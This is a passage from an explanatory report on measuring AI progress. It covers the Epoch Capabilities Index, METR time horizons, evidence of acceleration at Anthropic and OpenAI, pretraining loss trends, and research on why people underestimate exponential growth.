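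The difficulty is a lack of shared tests. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from between 2019 and 2023. Adding the roughly 100 scores from those years lowered their estimate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. It also produced a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the sparse early data are misleading. The uncertainty is large even in early 2023, when the 90% interval for LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from that February, is 18 points wide, more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

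The method can go back only to about 2019. The 38 benchmarks included SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which are language tests from that year, so the method can in principle place a 2019 model on the scale.

Chess programs and image classifiers can't be joined into one series with language models, because they have no tests in common with them. Stockfish produces only chess moves, and AlexNet can only assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, so neither could attempt any question in SuperGLUE. Epoch AI also leaves out Elo ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, but that obstacle is minor, since an Elo rating can be converted into an expected score against a fixed opponent.

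A present-day model that can play chess and label photographs could link the benchmarks for those tasks, but the result would make little sense. Stockfish would rank far above GPT-5 based on chess but score zero on every other benchmark, so no single value of C would fit both results.

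## Is the growth exponential, and has it sped up?

The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Over the same period, and for many of the same models, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The two results are compatible because the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so whether the growth is exponential depends on the scale. Most measures rose faster in 2024, as reasoning models arrived. The evidence for another speed-up since late 2025 is less firm, because it comes mainly from inside two companies and outsiders can check only part of it.

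### One trend on two scales

At the recent rates of 14 index points and 2.8 doublings a year, each doubling of the horizon has been worth about 5 points:

h = h0 · 2^((E − E0)/5)

E is a model's ECI score, h is its time horizon, and E0 and h0 are the same two values for a reference model. The table uses GPT-5 as the reference, with a score of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes. For five other models, it compares the horizons predicted from their scores in Epoch AI's data with METR's estimates.

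| Model | ECI | Horizon predicted from ECI | METR's estimate | METR's interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 69 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 142 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7 hours | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

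The predictions for the four newer models fall inside METR's intervals. The prediction for GPT-4 is too high, but GPT-4's ECI score is uncertain by several points, and a difference of only five points corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose 29 points while the horizon doubled 7.7 times, which is closer to 4 points per doubling. With either figure, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, as long as a doubling takes about the same number of points at every level.

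The two measures agree partly because they share a formula. METR's curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t can also take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the ECI's formula, with ln h replacing the model's capability and ln t replacing the benchmark's difficulty. METR's horizon is in effect a capability score converted from a logarithm back into hours.

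The exponential is still an empirical finding, not an artefact of the algebra. METR gets t by timing people or asking experts. It found that AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and that ln h rises steadily from one year to the next, but the formula didn't guarantee either result.

### Does capability have a unit?

The deeper objection is that nobody knows what an equal step in capability would be. Benchmarks are fairly good at showing which of two models is better, but much worse at showing by how much. Researchers can stretch or squeeze the differences among the best models without changing the order of any models, yet progress looks exponential on the stretched scale and flat on the squeezed one. On this view, whether growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale a researcher chooses.

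One reply is that some units are useful whether or not they measure capability. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a rise from one-hour to ten-hour tasks has a practical meaning that a 17-point rise in an index doesn't. The horizon also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one twice as long as another.

Hours give odd results as a measure of ability, though. The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. That gain of 7 hours exceeds the total gain from all earlier models, so by this measure ability grew more in those ten weeks than in the whole previous history of computing. Any exponential grows by more than its entire previous total whenever it more than doubles. People who find the conclusion about those ten weeks absurd are implicitly measuring ability on something closer to a logarithmic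 scale.

The exponential growth may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. A student might need ten seconds for a sum and a hundred hours for a hard research problem. The problem takes 36,000 times as long, but few people would call it 36,000 times as difficult. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, an AI that improves at a steady pace will have a time horizon that grows exponentially, and so would a child learning at a steady pace.

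More benchmark data can't settle this, since the same data fit both descriptions. The claim that the length of tasks has grown exponentially is sound because it specifies a unit, but no measurement shows that models have become exponentially more intelligent.

### Do diminishing returns make progress linear?

Some critics accept that the inputs grow exponentially but argue that language models improve only linearly, because each gain requires several times as much input as the last. This is true on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which rises with the logarithm of compute.

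The cost of running models can show something similar. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 essay, looks at Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 20 types of puzzle. The leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro scored notably lower and cost $1.27. The essay suggests that the exponential growth in METR's horizon may likewise just reflect growing amounts of computing on each task, once models are good enough to benefit from working longer.

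That may well be part of why the growth is exponential, but it doesn't make the growth linear. The returns also look steeply diminishing only on some scales. Since 2023 the horizon has grown by a factor of 6.9 a year and training compute by a factor of about 5, so the return on each operation, measured in hours of human work, has risen. Better algorithms account for some of that rise. If effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grew 15-fold a year, each doubling of it came with about 0.7 of a doubling in the horizon, which is a mildly diminishing return.

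### How far away is the ceiling?

Many exponentials in nature and industry turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. Suppose that E is the exponential along which growth begins and K is the ceiling. The standard S-curve is

S = E / (1 + E/K)

Algebra gives (E − S)/E = S/K, so the S-curve lies below its matching exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. Its growth rate falls by the same fraction. The table shows what this would mean for a horizon that began by doubling every 131 days.

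| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Time left until half the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 132 days | 29 months |
| 10% | 10% | 146 days | 14 months |
| 25% | 25% | 175 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | 262 days | none |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential. METR's estimates for single models can be off by a factor of two, so that gap would be too small to detect. The slower doubling time of 146 days would also fall within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. The data therefore can't rule out or support a ceiling ten times as high as the present frontier, and any fitted estimate of the ceiling would mostly reflect noise.

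The last column shows that growth could go from indistinguishable from an exponential to half its original rate in 14 months. But the horizon would still grow fivefold in that time, and would then double once more before levelling off. Someone who expects a ceiling soon needs a reason from outside the curve, such as a shortage of chips or training data. They also need a reason to think that no new method will get around it, since Roger Moore's plateau in speech recognition also looked like a ceiling but proved temporary.

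*Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes its strongest case with benchmarks scored in percentages, where ceilings are easier to find. It replies to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who had fitted exponentials to four such benchmarks. One was GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts. Mollick's curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, when the best model had 83%. The curve would have passed 100% around 21 April. The essay concludes that S-curves fit all four benchmarks better and that progress is therefore slowing.

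The first half of that conclusion is right, since Mollick's charts were poor evidence for exponential progress. The second half doesn't follow. Scores have to level off as they approach the test's maximum, and when they follow a logistic S-curve, the odds of success are growing exponentially, so the better-fitting curves are equally poor evidence against exponential progress.

### The break in 2024

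It is easier to test whether progress has sped up than whether it is exponential, because the test for a speed-up can use any scale on which earlier progress was steady. A speed-up appears as a steeper line on the ECI and as an upward bend on a logarithmic chart of the horizon.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curve shapes to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. The shapes ranged from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest. One shape consisted of two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Because the fit used the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line meant that the horizon was growing exponentially, and an upward curve meant that it was growing faster than exponentially.

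A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, predicted the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first cut-off date was June 2024. Epoch AI also reran the comparison with some of the data left out, and treated a curve as roughly as good as the best one if it performed better in at least 5% of those reruns.

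On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the ECI, for example, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line may understate how fast models would have improved without the new method, since it includes models from 2025, when developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning.

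Several upward-bending curves fit the data almost as well. The test shows that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or has kept speeding up. The difference between those possibilities is hard to see over two years but large over five.

The date of the speed-up is also less certain than the speed-up itself. Epoch AI earlier estimated that ECI growth rose by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizon rose by 40% in October 2024. April is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but the method may explain the early date. If scores jump in September and the two fitted lines have to meet, the steeper line has to start before September to reach the higher scores in time.

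A single line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best, with no break in the trend. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did show faster progress focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

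Another possible explanation is that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, and reasoning models are good at those things. If the newer tests also separate models more sharply than the older ones, steady progress would look faster once models moved on to them. METR's collection similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and models moved from the first group to the second at about the same time. The ECI and the horizon may therefore be distorted in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. WeirdML's lack of a break fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's. The rise is real under either explanation, but its size in 2024 could be partly an artifact of measurement.

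If reinforcement learning did cause the speed-up, it might have been temporary. Developers at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. In November 2026 the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still 10-fold a year.

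### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

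The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some of its unreleased models. Its slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

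The rest of the evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take largely on trust METR's tentative estimate that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

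The public data also fit more than one explanation. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors, so a chart of public models alone could show a single jump with no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and that including the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But there may have been both a jump and a change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the points quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because only a change of pace would continue.

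In a more interesting challenge, nostalgebraist accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, points out that the 2024 break on the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, and each led the field after its own speed-up, so the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up twice and reached four times its old pace. Anthropic's break may therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier.

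The public scores fit that description. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best score rose at a fairly steady pace of about 16 points a year between September 2024 and April 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about why the faster pace has lasted. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

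The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even when no company's own growth rate rises, if a faster-growing company is overtaking a slower one. AI revenue is an example. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows a constant 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows a constant 10-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

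### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while compute still contributes 1, algorithmic progress must triple to 3.

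Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing. If experimental computing stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and she raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

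The answer depends on the weight given to labour. In Douglas and Verstyuk's model of research, that weight is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so tripling algorithmic progress takes about 4 times as much labour rather than 9 times. Staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence for the higher number, since people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

A doubling also matters for policy because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

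A few weeks earlier, in October 2026, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies with different internal indices, and Anthropic may have found better uses for AI in research or started from a slower pace. A company's description of its own progress can also change quickly. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

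### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

The most dramatic figure of 2026 comes from pretraining loss rather than test questions. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss and proposed it as a common measure for the industry.

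*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

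The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier decline was slow. Under the power law relating loss to compute, a decline seven times as steep requires about seven times as many doublings of effective compute each year. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing 5-fold a year, it would now have to grow 78,000-fold a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow 17-fold, which is close to common estimates for the field in normal times. The power law may not hold exactly for OpenAI's code, but the comparison suggests that progress was unusually slow in the years before 2026.

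gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches the same view from public information. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. It had also built up computing power in the meantime, which allowed several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it is the explanation to beat.

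The size of the improvement is slightly hard to explain by catch-up alone. If the steeper line held from February to mid-November, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken five years at the earlier rate. A two-year backlog can explain that only if a normal pace would have been more than twice what OpenAI managed. If the backlog is the main cause, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has used it up, and a few more models should be enough to show whether it does.

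Capability can rise without a fall in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gain equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. This is also why the speed-up of 2024 doesn't appear in OpenAI's curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he says loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

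Conversely, it is unclear why a sevenfold change in loss has had so little visible effect on the ECI. METR offered a possible answer on 5 December 2026, in a note it described as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning before an answer. This skill counts towards the ECI but not the loss. A model could therefore predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from thinking for longer, which would keep its ECI score close to the old trend line.

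## Why is one year of progress hard to see?

By most estimates, the length of tasks that AI can finish has grown at least fourfold a year since 2023, yet people who use AI every week often feel that little has changed since last year. Over a single year, measurement errors can hide much of the difference between two models. Most people also judge AI by questions that older models could already answer. People tend to underestimate compounding growth too, but this bias distorts their view of the future more than their view of the past year.

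### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran what seems to be the first published experiment on it. They showed people a rising series of numbers and asked them to extend it by intuition. Nine in ten gave an answer less than half the correct one, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

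According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people who extend an exponential series seem to multiply by the same factor at each step, which is correct, but their factor is far too small because they perceive less than a fifth of the exponent. If a series multiplies by 2.7 at each step, people continue it as though it grew by little more than 20%. After four steps, the true series has grown about 55-fold, while their version has only about doubled.

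Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and notes that researchers cite it increasingly often. Hamann also treats it as an example of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth. Later experiments are therefore better evidence for the bias.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested 569 people from a panel that represents the US population. Participants had a week to answer at home, could use any tools they liked and earned more for accurate answers. One question asked what $100 would be worth after 20 periods of growth at 10%. The correct answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and gets $300. To describe answers in between, Levy and Tasoff used this formula:

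perceived growth = (1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

Here i is the growth rate, T is the number of periods and a is the person's accuracy. When a is 1 the formula gives true exponential growth, and when a is 0 it gives a straight line. The median participant had an accuracy of 0.53, which implies an answer of about $375. A third of participants had an accuracy of 0, and only 4% were fully correct. Levy and Tasoff gave some participants a graph of the growth with an adjustable time span, but the graph didn't improve their answers.

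About 74% of participants gave the right answer when the money grew for only one period, because there was nothing to compound. People can therefore predict the next step well but be far off about later ones. Someone with an accuracy of 0 who learns that METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days will correctly expect it to double in the next 131 days. But they will expect it to be 3.8 times as long after one year, when the trend gives 6.9 times, and 9.4 times as long after three years, when the trend gives about 330 times.

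Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used an interest-rate question from American surveys of 1977 and 1983 to estimate how strong this bias was in each household. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other differences.

### Can people learn to correct it?

In March 2020, when coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

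These participants were estimating the recent past, with the numbers constantly in the news. If people remember AI in the same way, they overestimate what last year's models could do, so the improvement since then looks smaller than it was. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Lammers and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one experiment, they warned some participants that people often imagine steady growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their estimates. In another, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who did this in five steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go.

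Wagenaar's earlier studies found that extrapolating year by year made no difference. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants learned more readily because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If so, a short explanation might help less with AI benchmarks, which few people have reason to worry about.

The wording of the growth rate also affects how much people underestimate growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), one group read that an infection grew by 26% a day and another that it doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct number of cases was just under a million, but the median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Levy and Tasoff's formula also predicts smaller errors when people think in longer periods, because fewer periods leave less compounding to overlook.

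Logarithmic charts help for a similar reason. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) tested 122 people on charts of an epidemic. They underestimated future growth most on linear charts, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced, and came much closer on logarithmic ones. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they extended linear ones precisely, with little bias. A logarithmic axis turns an exponential curve into a straight line, which people can extend well. Readers still have to remember that each step up the axis multiplies the value.

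### Do people misjudge AI in the same way?

Nathan Meikle, who teaches business at the University of Kansas, tested exponential growth bias on AI. According to the university's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of this bias. They also rejected unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Correct arithmetic may therefore not be enough to change what people expect.

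Other direct evidence is scarce. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress, was due to run until September 2026. Its researchers have kept secret which outcomes they measure so that participants can't find out.

The experiments with number series apply only partly to AI. In those experiments, the correct answer is the one that continues the growth. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", and nobody can guarantee that AI progress will. Many things that start out growing exponentially level off, so someone who expects AI to slow down may have a different view about chips or data rather than be misjudging exponential growth.

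The bias also applies only to quantities that compound, such as the time horizon, training compute and spending. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen steadily by 14 points a year, so someone who extends it in a straight line isn't making this mistake.

Most people never see AI progress measured over time, so they judge it by the answers they get from a chatbot. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people judge AI as they would judge a person. A person who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one too, so the failure is good evidence of low ability. The same inference is misleading for AI models, which often fail easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. People who make it can let one silly mistake outweigh a year of improvement on difficult problems.

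*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 experiments in which people became especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after watching it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. But the paper also describes people who overestimate how much a bigger model will help with their work. According to *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, rare, impressive outputs spread most widely, so the public takes them for normal performance. Someone who expects every answer to match the best examples on social media will find even a much better model disappointing.

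### How long does growth take to show above the noise?

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, two models released 76 days apart should differ by a factor of only 1.5, well below that spread, while models released a year apart should differ by a factor of 6.9, which exceeds it.

A rough calculation shows how far apart two models must be released for the growth between them to be detectable. If every model has an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, two horizons must differ by a factor of about 2.8 to be statistically distinguishable at the 5% level. At the trend's rate, horizons take 195 days, or about six and a half months, to grow that much. Even with that gap, the difference would not be statistically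 significant in about half of all comparisons. A 90% chance of detecting the growth requires a gap of about ten and a half months.

This is somewhat pessimistic. METR gives all the models the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts their horizons in the same direction, and the models' relative positions are more certain than their individual horizons. But the January 2026 estimates roughly match the calculation. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, ended at 106 minutes and overlapped with the intervals for o3, released in April, and Claude Opus 4, released in May. GPT-5, released in August, was the first model whose interval started above 106 minutes, with a lower limit of 117.

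Fitting a line through many models averages out much of this noise, so METR can estimate a doubling time even though each model's time horizon is very uncertain. Someone comparing last month's chatbot with this month's has only two data points, too few to average out the noise.

A short window also hides the shape of the growth. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every 131 days with a straight line between the same two end points.

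| Length of window | Value at the end | Halfway, on the exponential | Halfway, on the straight line | Straight line too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76 days | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2% |
| 131 days | 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 1 year | 6.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 50% |
| 2 years | 48 | 6.9 | 24 | 250% |

No measurement of AI capability is precise enough to detect a gap of 2% or 6%, so exponential growth looks linear over a few months, and a straight line describes those months accurately. But extending the line leads to large errors. The line through the first 76 days reaches 3.4 after a year, which is half the true value.

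### Many small releases

Developers release new models so often that each one improves only a little on the last. METR's older table of horizons includes ten models released in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 30 days apart. On the trend, horizons grow by only 17% in 30 days.

Not every release improves on the best existing model either, so someone who always switched to the newest model would sometimes have switched to a worse one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 122 minutes on the same tasks, compared with 138 minutes for GPT-5, released a month earlier.

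Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more points on the same curve can make their extrapolations worse. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same exponential curves. Some students saw one curve as 3, 20, 148, while others saw it as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The correct answer was about 8,100 for both. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, but still too low.

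Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted that students who saw fewer numbers would give larger answers, because they assumed that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as more numbers fill the gap. Their analysis complicates that explanation, because the students with fewer numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to give large answers. Either way, a person who saw only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would probably expect more progress over the next few years than a person who had used every model in between.

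### A year without a new record

Progress at the frontier can also pause for months. GPT-4 led the ECI for eleven and a half months from March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then was just over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

The leading score rose 16.5 points between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of o1 in December 2024, or more than 9 points a year. Yet at the start of 2024, it had not risen for more than nine months, and extrapolating from that period alone would have suggested that AI had almost stopped improving.

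During the flat stretch, nobody could use a model clearly better than GPT-4, mostly because GPT-4 had started so far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that scores for models without reasoning training rise by 6 points a year, so a lead of almost a year is about 6 points, which other developers spent the year closing. The exact length of the lead is uncertain, because the interval around GPT-4's score is more than 9 points wide and a rival may have caught up earlier.

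### Questions that older models could already answer

Whether a person notices a year of progress depends on what they ask. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, its odds of success halve whenever a task takes a person twice as long, and its horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year.

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate now | Success rate a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 99% |
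| 1 hour | 50% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 46% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 15% |

Someone who gives the model 20 three-minute tasks a week would go from seeing about one failure a week to one every seven weeks. That large improvement is easy to miss because the model was already getting nearly all of the answers right. Someone who gives it day-long projects would see it go from usually failing to succeeding almost half the time. Real models' success rates fall less steeply with task length than this example assumes, so the actual changes would be smaller, but the pattern would be the same.

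Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects from history to genetics, rose slowly from 2023 to 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than four percentage points in two years. Progress really was slow for someone who used a chatbot mainly to look things up, but over the same two years the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 3.5 minutes to two hours, a factor of about 35.

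### Abilities that appear late

On difficult problems, improvement can go unnoticed for the opposite reason, because the score stays close to zero. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

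The odds of a right answer grew about 770-fold in those 14 months. If they grew at a constant rate, and had already been growing at that rate before the launch, the score would have followed this path:

| Date | Score | Attempts checked per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 0.2% | 500 |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20 |
| February 2026 | 59% | 1.7 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 1.02 |

Only the scores for July 2025 and September 2026 are measurements. Real progress came in jumps as developers released new models, and Epoch AI's revision changed some of the problems. But the calculation shows how steady improvement can seem sudden. On a test with a few dozen problems, a score of 0.2% is indistinguishable from zero, so the first seven months of improvement would not have been visible in the scores.

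The last column shows why models also become useful late. At the launch, a mathematician who needs an hour to check each attempt would have spent 20 hours per correct answer, which is hardly worth it. Seven months later, it would have taken less than two hours. The remaining gain, from 59% to 97.6%, would have saved much less time.

Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had misled people in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and that many people therefore expected meaningful progress to take years. The ECI's formula gives 36% for o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024, and 72% for GPT-5.

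A score near zero doesn't prove that rapid progress is coming. In July 2026, Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that they do. Improvement may be building up below the level the benchmark can detect, or there may be none, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### New tests and new definitions

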